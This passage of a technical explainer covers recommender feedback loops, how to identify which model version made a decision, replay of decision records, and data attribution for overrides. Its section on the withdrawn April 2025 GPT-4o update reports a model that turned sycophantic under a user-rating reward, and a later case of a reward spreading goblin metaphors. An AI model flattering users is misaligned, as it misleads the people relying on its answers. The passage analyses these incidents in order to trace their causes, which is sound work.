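| A, then A | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| A, then B | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| B, then A | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| B, then B | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |

A can gain two clicks, one click or none, and each result has a probability of one-third. The same holds for any number of viewers. With n viewers, any particular sequence in which A gains k clicks has the probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the clicks. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the total probability that A gains k clicks is

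n!/(k!(n − k)!) × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1)

The probability does not depend on k, so every result is equally likely. After 98 viewers the videos have 100 clicks between them, and A is as likely to have 1% of them as 50% or 99%. There is a 40% chance that one of the videos has at least 80% of the clicks. If the system had chosen by coin toss instead of by past clicks, a split that uneven would almost never happen.

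The shares also stabilize. If A has 80 of the first 100 clicks, its share will probably stay between about 72% and 87% however many viewers follow. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that viewers strongly and consistently prefer A, even though A's lead came only from luck among the first few viewers.

Recommender systems can also amplify small real differences in viewers' preferences. If viewers click on A 60% of the time they see it and on B 50% of the time, A's share of clicks eventually approaches 100%. B may still lead for a long time if it gets the early clicks.

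In this example, dividing clicks by showings would correctly show that the two videos are equally appealing, because everyone who saw either one clicked on it. But a real recommender chooses whom to show each video, so the people who saw A may differ from those who saw B, and their click rates no longer give a fair comparison.

### Simulating whole communities

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes differed and never changed. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked one based on how much they expected to like it and its position in a ranked list. The paper's formula gave the first item 6.3 times the weight of the tenth, so a user would choose the tenth over the first only if it seemed more than 6.3 times as good.

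One standard algorithm recommended popular items, another recommended items with suitable attributes, a third recommended items that a user's friends had chosen, and a fourth recommended items that fitted patterns in everyone's past choices (matrix factorisation). For comparison, the researchers added a random recommender and an ideal one based on what each user would enjoy. In some runs they trained the algorithms once, and in others they retrained them every round for 90 rounds.

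Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two people who each watched ten films, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is good because people with similar tastes should like similar things. The researchers therefore compared each score with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

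When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated retraining, every algorithm except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified, and the excess kept growing without making them better off. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose behaviour had converged most. Users' tastes did not change, so the extra similarity came from the recommender.

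In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the MovieLens website. In each of 20 rounds, they trained an algorithm, let simulated users choose from its recommendations and added those choices to the users' records. With all three algorithms they tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and fewer of the available films appeared in anyone's recommendations.

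The users' recorded tastes also drifted. Women had provided only about a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes drifted further than men's, towards the mix of genres that the mostly male population had initially preferred. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's representation of users' tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. But their simulated users chose films only by position in the list, so a woman could not skip a popular film because she disliked it. Real users can skip films they dislike, which would slow the drift.

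*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines how recommendations could change people's tastes. In its main simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For most of the items that end up on top, a click raises μ by a small amount, at most 0.01, and a showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. At μ = 0 the user clicks half the time, so interest tends neither to rise nor to fall. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest tends to rise, which makes clicks still more likely. From there, 200 more clicks than non-clicks could raise μ to 3 and the click rate to 95%.

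Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest degenerate if it can move arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing the same item forever. The choice of recommender affects only how fast it happens. They compared five recommenders that each showed a user five of 100 items at a time, over 5,000 steps. Interests moved fastest under a recommender that knew which items would change them the most, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly. Two algorithms that had to learn by experiment were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. In this setting, making a model more accurate, the usual goal, speeds up the feedback loop.

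The result depends on the assumption that liking something makes a person like it more. The paper's equations also include a case where each showing pulls interest back toward a stable level, as might happen if people get bored. Which case applies probably depends on the kind of content, and a simulation cannot determine that.

### Can the recommender's influence be subtracted?

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate users' own ratings from the recommender's influence, using only a table of ratings and no record of what the system had recommended. They treat each observed table as the sum of two parts:

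R_observed = R_true + R_recommended

R_true contains the ratings that users would have given without the recommender. In the model, recommendations come from similarities between items, so they strengthen patterns that the ratings already contain, such as a tendency for people who like one science-fiction film to like others. If a pattern originally has strength σ, its observed strength is

σ_observed = σ / (1 − ασ²)

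where α, between 0 and 1, reflects how often users follow recommendations. If α is 1, a weak pattern with a strength of 0.2 rises only to 0.21, while a strong one rises from 0.8 to 2.2. The method measures the observed strengths and solves the equation for σ.

Sinha and colleagues then estimated what share of the ratings in several datasets the recommender had affected. Their estimates were 4 to 5% for a collection of joke ratings that they treat as free of recommendations, 27% for Netflix and 28 to 38% for three MovieLens datasets. Of 40 television shows with more than one season, 31 had a higher score for recommender influence on the first season than on the second. This pattern seems plausible, because people who have just watched the first season hardly need a recommendation to find the next.

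The percentages are rough. The model assumes that the recommender's influence does not outweigh users' own tastes, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that only interviews could establish which recommendations people had followed. In a music experiment, the method gave a score of 15% when listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song and 11% when they could not, so a moderate score can arise with little or no feedback. Sinha and colleagues suggest that Netflix scored lower than MovieLens because its recommendations matched people's tastes better, but Netflix would also have scored lower if its customers had followed fewer recommendations.

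### What happens on real platforms

Studies of real platforms often find that recommendations matter less than the simulations might suggest, partly because people click on recommendations for things they would have found anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks up winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but who may have been about to search for a hat. Measured by simple click counts, recommenders account for roughly 10 to 30% of a site's activity. The paper estimates that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks it studied would probably have happened without the recommendations.

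*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) studies the same question for political videos. The researchers had automated accounts (bots) watch the videos in real people's viewing histories, so that YouTube would treat each bot like the person it copied. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had chosen, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan content. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, but the home page changed more slowly.

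Jiang and colleagues cite a similar finding from Facebook, where Bakshy, Messing and Adamic concluded in 2015 that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender generally pushes people towards partisan extremes. It does not rule out a slower loop in which recommendations change people's tastes, because bots have no tastes to change. The bots' viewing histories also came from real YouTube users, so earlier recommendations may have influenced what looks like the users' own preference. The experiment measures only what the recommender adds after that. It also provides little evidence about the kind of convergence that Chaney and colleagues simulated, in which viewers of cookery or music videos gradually come to watch the same things.

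### Correcting for what the system showed

The standard correction for biased exposure is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that the system would show a particular item to a particular user. The method gives more weight to clicks from users who were unlikely to see the item, because each of them stands in for many similar users who did not see it. The estimated click rate if everyone saw the item is

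V = (1/n) Σ (c_i / p_i)

Here n is the number of users, including those who did not see the item. The sum covers only the users who saw it, c_i is 1 if user i clicked and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability that the model version in use at the time would show user i the item.

In this invented example, a recommender shows a chess video mainly to chess fans. Fans click on it 50% of the time and other people 10% of the time.

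| Users | Probability of seeing the video | Times shown | Clicks | Clicks ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chess fans | 0.9 | 900 | 450 | 500 |
| 1,000 others | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The raw click rate is 460 out of 1,000, or 46%. The weighted estimate is 600 out of 2,000, or 30%, which is what the rate would be if all 2,000 people had seen the video.

The correction works only with the probabilities that applied when each user saw the video. Suppose the platform released a new version the next day that shows the video to fans with probability 0.6 and to others with probability 0.4. An analyst who did not know which version had produced the log, and used the new probabilities, would get 450/0.6 + 10/0.4 = 775 weighted clicks and an estimate of 39%, and could not detect the error from the clicks.

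When the parameters change every few minutes, it can be impossible to reconstruct later how likely the system was to show an item. Monolith, for instance, updated its serving model by the minute but saved the training servers' parameters only once a day. It is safer to log the probability and the model version each time the system shows an item. Chaney and colleagues urge platforms to record at least which recommender was in use when they collected data on users' behaviour. In their preliminary test, weighting the data made simulated users better off and reduced the excess similarity between them.

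TikTok may face this difficulty in the United States. Nkhwashu (2026), in *TikTok launches new entity to avert US ban*, reports that the new US joint venture will retrain the recommendation algorithm on data from US users. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, doubt that this would remove any political slant already built into ByteDance's algorithm, and they want independent researchers to test it. The loop is another reason for doubt, because data from before the handover record how Americans responded to what ByteDance's recommender showed them. Training on those data could bring back some of that recommender's choices unless the venture also has the display probabilities.

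Even with perfect records, the weights can make the estimate very unstable. If the system had only a 0.1% chance of showing someone a video, a single click from that person counts as 1,000. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the original bias. If the probability was zero, weighting can't help because there are no clicks to adjust.

Weighting also doesn't remove the effect of past recommendations on users' tastes. If they have made someone fonder of chess, as in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a correctly weighted estimate will include that fondness. Old logs also can't show how people would respond to a new ranking over time. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) therefore tested changes to Instagram's feed on live traffic, randomly assigning users to four versions that each received 3% of it. The ranking considers both the predicted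 chance that someone will share a post outside Instagram and how often that person shares posts anyway, since a share from someone who shares nearly everything is weak evidence that the post is special.

### The price of random recommendations

A recommender that always shows the highest-scoring item gives every other item zero probability of being shown. Exploration means sometimes showing lower-scoring items to learn about them. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes fully random recommendation as an immediate way to avoid a feedback loop, but looks for another method because random recommendations would be poor for users.

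Platforms usually compromise by choosing at random only a small part of the time. Suppose a platform makes ten million recommendations a day from 1,000 items and picks 5% of them at random. Users click on the best item 10% of the time and on a random one 2% of the time. The platform then loses 40,000 of the million clicks it would get by always showing the best item, or 4%. Each item gets about 500 random showings a day, which is enough for a rough estimate of its appeal. With 100 million items, the same number of random showings would reach only one item in 200 each day, so the platform would lose as many clicks and learn much less about each item.

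More selective methods focus exploration on items with little data. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to the scores of items it has rarely shown. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the item with the highest draw. An item that has rarely been shown has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. Both methods waste fewer recommendations on items that users clearly dislike. But basic UCB doesn't choose items at random, so its logs lack the probabilities that inverse propensity weighting needs. Thompson sampling does, although engineers may have to estimate the probabilities by repeating the draw many times.

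Exploration gives the system better data, but it does not necessarily stop the feedback loop from making users' interests more extreme. When Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to the recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, those interests became extreme faster, because the random choices turned up items that were even more self-reinforcing. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the process. Continually adding new items worked better for some recommenders. UCB, which must try every new item first, almost stopped the drift even when the number of items grew slowly, and Thompson sampling stopped it when new items arrived at a constant rate. The two recommenders that did not explore kept driving interests to extremes however many new items were added.

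## Which version of the model made a given decision?

A developer can identify exactly which version made a decision if it freezes and numbers each version and logs the number with every output. This works just as well when updates are frequent. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 versions a year, and a computer can easily look up any one of them. The log should also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the whole parameter file. Changing even one parameter gives a different hash, so an engineer can check years later that a saved file is the one that ran.

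In many systems, however, the parameters used to answer a request were never saved as a checkpoint, or the output depended on much besides the parameters.

### Serving models that match no checkpoint

*QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta keeps one of its largest advertising models up to date. The model takes up terabytes, and copying all of it to hundreds of servers around the world can take hours, during which the serving model gets stale. After seven hours without an update, its accuracy was more than 0.6% worse than an up-to-date model's, and Meta tolerates a loss of only 0.01%. Sending only the changed parameters would hardly help, because training changes 58% of the model in ten minutes.

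QuickUpdate sends a selection instead. Embeddings make up more than 99% of the model, stored in tables with one row per user or item. Every ten minutes, the software ranks the rows by how much a running record of their gradients has changed since the last update, and sends the top 5% to the servers. The serving model after update i is

S_i = M(S_(i−1), P_i)

where P_i is the package of new rows and M copies them over the old ones. Every six hours, a full update replaces everything.

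The packages overlap heavily because the same busy rows keep changing, so over six hours they cover only 7.3% of all rows. Just before a full update, about 93% of the rows on a server are six hours old and the rest date from many different moments in training, a combination that no training checkpoint contained. Even a full update differs from the training copy, because the software leaves out rows that seem inactive and stores the remaining numbers with fewer digits.

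The servers also keep answering requests while new parameters arrive, so they may use old rows, new rows or a mixture for a given request. Matam and colleagues found that this improved accuracy, since users benefit from the first new rows without waiting for the last. A server that had loaded 70% of a full update already had about 94% of the gain. But each mixture exists only briefly on one server, and nobody saves it. An engineer who has kept the full updates and the packages can rebuild the model as it was before and after loading. If both versions give the same answer, the mixture probably did too, but if they differ, the engineer can't tell from the record which answer the mixture would have produced.

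A single recommendation can also involve several models. Meta uses separate models for retrieving candidates and for the early and late stages of ranking, and each has different requirements for fresh data, according to @Scale (2025). Attributing one recommended video may therefore require recording the version of each model involved.

### Several versions at once

During an A/B test or a staged rollout, in which a new version reaches a growing share of users, more than one version is running, so the date of a decision is not enough to identify which one made it. If a rollout proceeds steadily over 24 hours, an output produced six hours in has a 25% chance of coming from the new version.

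Local adaptation can give different models the same version number. Oslo University Hospital retrained VIOLA-AI on its own radiologists' corrections and called the result version 3. If a second hospital had retrained version 2 on its own radiologists' corrections, its version 3 would have had different parameters. Some systems keep a small set of extra parameters for each user, so their version numbers have to identify the user too.

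Even with one version in use, requests can take different routes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some Claude models gave worse answers that August and September. Anthropic runs the models on three kinds of hardware and in several groups of servers. From 5 August, a fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

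Two other faults overlapped with this one. A configuration error on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A compiler bug sometimes made the software exclude the most probable next word, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A log containing only the model's name would have looked normal in all of these cases. Anthropic also found the faults hard to trace because its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

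### Learning outside the parameters

When a system learns through a separate memory, the checkpoint alone is not enough to identify the version that made a decision. For example, a hospital tool might look up three similar past cases, with the radiologists' corrections, before it reads a scan. If a radiologist corrected a missed fracture on Monday, the tool could retrieve that correction on Tuesday and flag a fracture it would have missed the week before. The system has learned from an override, but the checkpoint and its hash have not changed.

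System prompts, the standing instructions a developer puts before a user's request, have a similar effect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. The developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

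Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 to three changes in the software around its models.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed or tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
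| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

A user could have encountered two of these problems at once on 5 April and none of them on 12 April. Each change also affected a different group of users, so together they looked like a vague decline. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly, without Claude Code or Anthropic's related tools.

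Some of the evidence came from logs on users' own machines. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the tool had begun to edit code sooner, after less research. This pattern fits the faults that Anthropic later described, but identifying the cause of the change required the company's own records.

### Changes behind one name

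Customers often know a model only by its product name, and the provider may change what runs behind it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same months.

The fall in GPT-4's score is weaker evidence of a decline in mathematical ability than it seems. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite, which guarantees a score of about 50%. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6%. Chen and colleagues could make these comparisons because OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots.

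Where no dated snapshot exists, an outsider can test whether the outputs have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of answers from a provider with a sample from a reference copy of the model. Their measure of the difference is

D = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the provider's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

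Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the similarity of two answers is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the provider's model 70% of the time, D is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If the two models behaved identically, D would be zero, apart from chance variation. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token.

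In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models failed the test, giving answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A provider could fail without swapping the model, for example by compressing the weights to save money, adding a hidden watermark or setting up the sampling incorrectly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) stresses that substitution can also be unintentional.

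The risk is greater with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran the same test on several of them and found that the models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave different answers from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, since the test covers only the questions asked.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper way to monitor a service. They send it the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over repeated requests. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway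 to AI models, return log probabilities.

They monitored 189 services for over four months. They detected 2.2 changes per service per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Some of these may have been changes to hardware or software rather than to the model, because the test responds to any systematic difference. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression and new system prompts among the changes that people may encounter in such monitoring.

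A provider that sends only some requests to another model is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers choose different sampling settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for a common shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. With 200 requests, it usually detected a provider that sent 10% of them to another model, and it rarely flagged an honest one.

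*API-TAIL* was weakest at distinguishing neighbouring releases, which matters most for a system that updates often. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, under ordinary user settings, the detection rate was 69% for a copy from one provider and 0% for a copy from the developer's own platform. Versions five hours apart would usually be far more alike than successive releases. The test also needs the advertised model's weights, which the makers of closed models don't publish. Its most important limitation is that it evaluates a service, so a patient or programmer cannot use it to find out which model wrote a particular answer. Only the provider's records can show that.

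### One version, different answers

Even the version that made a decision may not give the same answer again, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely words. If the software saves the seed, the number used to generate the random choices, it can make the same choices again. At a temperature of zero, the choices should not be random, because the model always takes the most likely word.

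In practice, answers vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

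The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, which can slightly change the result through rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change can decide between them. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

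Identical weights can also give different results on different hardware. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models at temperature zero on 12 setups, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across the setups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That is fewer than three of the competition's 30 questions, but it is still a large effect for identical weights. The variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists driver versions and library updates as causes.

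Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by fixing the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. A speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results with widely used serving software. Across 50 trials, some tests produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every test produced exactly one in deterministic mode.

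When a model gives a scan a single score, rounding usually changes only a late decimal place, so it affects the decision only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold. A long chain of reasoning is much more sensitive to rounding, because one different token early on can change everything after it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering shows how much a company can establish when it has kept its old versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had by then released five major updates under the name "GPT-4o" in less than a year. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The post gives enough dates to work out which version a ChatGPT user would have been talking to.

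| Date in April 2025 | What answered as GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before the 24th | The earlier version, except for a few users in an A/B test |
| 24th to 25th | Either version, as the rollout proceeded |
| 26th to late on the 27th | The new version |
| Late on the 27th to the 28th | The new version with a revised system prompt |
| 28th to 29th | Either version, during a rollback of about 24 hours |
| After the rollback | The earlier version |

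Strong evidence links the fault to this release. The flattery became obvious within days of the rollout, and returning to the earlier version brought back more balanced answers. The date alone identifies the version if a complaint is about a conversation on 26 April, but for one on the 28th, someone would need the server's log and would have to know which system prompt was in force.

OpenAI was much less able to trace the fault to a single change. The update included a reward based on users' ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward flattery. It also found that stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, but found no evidence that they did so broadly.

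Each change gave good results on its own, but this is weak evidence that any of them was harmless, because OpenAI had no release test for flattery at the time. To find the cause, it would have had to train variants of the model with different combinations of the changes. The thumbs-up reward was necessary for the flattery if a model with every other change stopped flattering, and sufficient if a model with only that reward flattered. Three changes allow eight combinations, and each extra change doubles the number. OpenAI's account reports no such experiment, so the thumbs-up reward remains a plausible contributor rather than a proven cause.

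OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI compared outputs from training and found that the reward for this personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, probably helped by later training on the models' own outputs. This fault was easier to trace than flattery because goblins are much easier to count, and investigators could test the suspected reward directly on the saved outputs.

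### What to record

A decision record stores the information needed to reconstruct one decision. Each field below guards against at least one of the problems described above.

| Field | What to store | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A unique number and the exact time | Links the output to later events |
| Input | The data exactly as the model received them, including earlier messages | Software may crop a scan or drop part of a conversation |
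| Version | A hash of the parameters, for every model involved | One name can cover many versions |
| Partial updates | The last full update, the last package applied and whether loading was under way | The serving model may match no checkpoint |
| Route | Hospital or user, test group, server group and software version | Several versions or configurations may run at once |
| Added text | System prompt, memories, retrieved corrections and results from tools | The system can learn outside its parameters |
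| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, seed and reasoning effort | The same version can answer differently |
| Machine | GPU type and number, numerical precision, library versions, and batch size or deterministic mode | Rounding depends on all of these |
| Raw output | Every token or the full score, and any threshold applied | Two versions may give the same diagnosis with different scores |
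| Display | What the person saw, and when | Software may shorten or hide an output |
| Human action | Who approved or overrode the output, when, and what they put in its place | The final decision may differ from the model's |

A hospital that buys access to a model over the internet cannot fill in all of these fields itself. It needs the provider to return a version identifier with each output and to keep that version for an agreed time. A hash can confirm that a file is the right one but cannot recreate it, so a hash of the parameters is useless once the provider has deleted them, and a hash of a scan cannot replace the scan. The full record is sensitive, so the hospital has to restrict access to it, but if the restrictions are too tight, investigators will have the same trouble as Anthropic's engineers.

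### Testing the record by replay

Replay means running a recorded decision again and comparing the results. An engineer loads the version with the recorded hash, restores the added text and settings, and runs the stored input in deterministic mode on equivalent hardware. If the original also ran in deterministic mode, the raw output should match exactly. A mismatch means the record is wrong or incomplete.

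It is best to test whether the records can reproduce past decisions before anyone complains. A developer can replay a random sample of recent decisions every week, while the old servers and software still exist. If 300 sampled decisions all match, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records would fail to reproduce their decisions. If Claude Code's requests had been replayable in this way, replaying them with the intended conversation history might have exposed the bug that deleted that history.

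A matching final answer is weak evidence of which version made the decision. The two versions of the lung tool Fibresolve nearly always agreed, so either would probably reproduce a given diagnosis. A matching raw score is much stronger evidence, because two versions will seldom agree to the sixth decimal place. Replaying the case on the versions before and after the suspected one is also useful, because if all three give the same diagnosis, the patient's result did not depend on the latest updates, whichever version was running.

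If the original request did not run in deterministic mode, the engineer can't expect a replay to match it exactly, but can replay it many times and count how often the recorded answer, or one with the same meaning, appears. If it never appears in 1,000 attempts, that suggests something is missing from the record. If it appears in 80, the recorded version could have produced it, but the versions just before and after may produce it just as often.

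### The cost of keeping every version

Most medical models are small enough that old versions can easily be stored. An imaging model with 100 million parameters takes up about 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so ten versions a year would need about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Meta (2026) describes an advertising model on the scale of a trillion parameters, which would take up about 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per parameter. The estimates below use that size and assume a storage price of $20 per TB per month.

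| What the developer keeps | Data added in a year | Monthly cost after one year |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy every five hours | 3,500 TB | $70,000 |
| A full copy every ten minutes | 105,000 TB | $2.1 million |
| A full copy every six hours and the differences every ten minutes, as in QuickUpdate | 7,600 TB | $150,000 |

The last row uses the average reported by Matam and colleagues for QuickUpdate, whose schedule sends 43.6% of the model's size each hour. Sending a full copy every ten minutes would take 600%, nearly 14 times as much. QuickUpdate already writes its packages to remote storage on their way to the servers, so an operator can keep them mostly by not deleting them. To rebuild the serving model at a given moment, an engineer loads the last full update before that moment and applies the packages that followed, in order, up to that moment.

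Engineers also store differences between checkpoints to recover from crashes during training. Gao, Acharya and colleagues at Meta built DECK for this purpose because frequent full checkpoints had become impractical for multi-terabyte models. Crash recovery requires only a recent checkpoint, but investigating a complaint may require the model version that made a decision years ago.

Storing only the differences between versions may save less space when training adjusts every parameter, as it does for Cursor's Composer. But many of those adjustments are tiny, and in the common 16-bit format bfloat16, a change of less than about 0.2% usually rounds back to the same stored number. A developer might therefore need to store only a fraction of the parameters each time.

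The decision records can also take up a lot of space. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so full records of an assumed 10 kilobytes each would add 4 TB a day, or about 1,500 TB a year. A company might reasonably keep every model version but only a sample of these records. A programmer asking about a suggestion from last year could then recover the right model but not the input it was given.

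## Can a decision be traced to the feedback that shaped the model?

Engineers can often estimate how a large group of approvals and overrides affected a model, but they can rarely do so reliably for a single one. A decision record can show which version produced an output, but the version's parameters don't show which doctors' judgements shaped them. Complete training records help, but the effect of one override still depends on the others and on the order in which the model learned from them.

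### Two overrides and one patient

Consider a model with only two weights, (0.4, 0.2). Each patient has two features. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score, and a score of 0.5 or more means "disease". After each override, the software applies a simple form of the usual update rule:

new weights = old weights + 0.5 × (label − score) × features

In override A, a doctor changes the diagnosis of a patient with features (1, 0) to "disease", so the label is 1. In override B, a doctor changes the diagnosis of a patient with features (1, 1) to "no disease", so the label is 0.

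| Order | Override | Score before the update | Change in the weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | A | 0.4 | (+0.30, 0) | (0.70, 0.20) |
| | B | 0.9 | (−0.45, −0.45) | (0.25, −0.25) |
| B then A | B | 0.6 | (−0.30, −0.30) | (0.10, −0.10) |
| | A | 0.1 | (+0.45, 0) | (0.55, −0.10) |

A new patient arrives with features (1, 0), so the score equals the first weight. The patient scores 0.25, "no disease", if the model learned from A and then B, but 0.55, "disease", if it learned from B and then A.

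In the first order, override A raised the new patient's score from 0.40 to 0.70, a contribution of 0.30. But if an engineer replays the training without A, the final score is 0.10 instead of 0.25, a drop of only 0.15. Both figures are correct, and they differ because A had also raised the score of B's patient, from 0.6 to 0.9, which made B's correction larger. Without A, B would have lowered the new patient's score by 0.30 instead of 0.45.

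The whole calculation fits in one line for each order. Let a be 1 if the training includes override A and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for B:

A then B: score = 0.4 + 0.3a − 0.3b − 0.15ab

B then A: score = 0.4 + 0.3a − 0.3b + 0.15ab

The last term matters only when the training includes both overrides, so it can't be attributed to either doctor alone, and any way of dividing it between them is a convention. Reversing the order of the overrides changes the term's sign, which is enough to change the diagnosis. Among a thousand overrides, 499,500 pairs can interact this way, and so can larger groups.

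Smaller steps weaken the interaction. With a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.5, each override alone would move the score by 0.03, and the last term would shrink to 0.0015. Real systems take much smaller steps than the example, but many more of them, so small interactions can add up.

The final weights also don't identify the feedback that produced them. A single override to "no disease" for a patient with features of about (0.55, 1.64) would also have changed the original weights to (0.25, −0.25). The hash would be the same, even though neither A nor B had happened.

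### Retraining without one example

Data attribution is the name for methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. The most direct of them is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model again without one example and compares the results:

effect of removing z = f(θ(D without z)) − f(θ(D))

Here D is the training data, θ(D) is the parameters that training on D produces, and f is the output of interest, such as one patient's score. The developer must have kept all the training data and the training program. Checking each of 50,000 overrides would take 50,000 training runs, which is infeasible for a large model.

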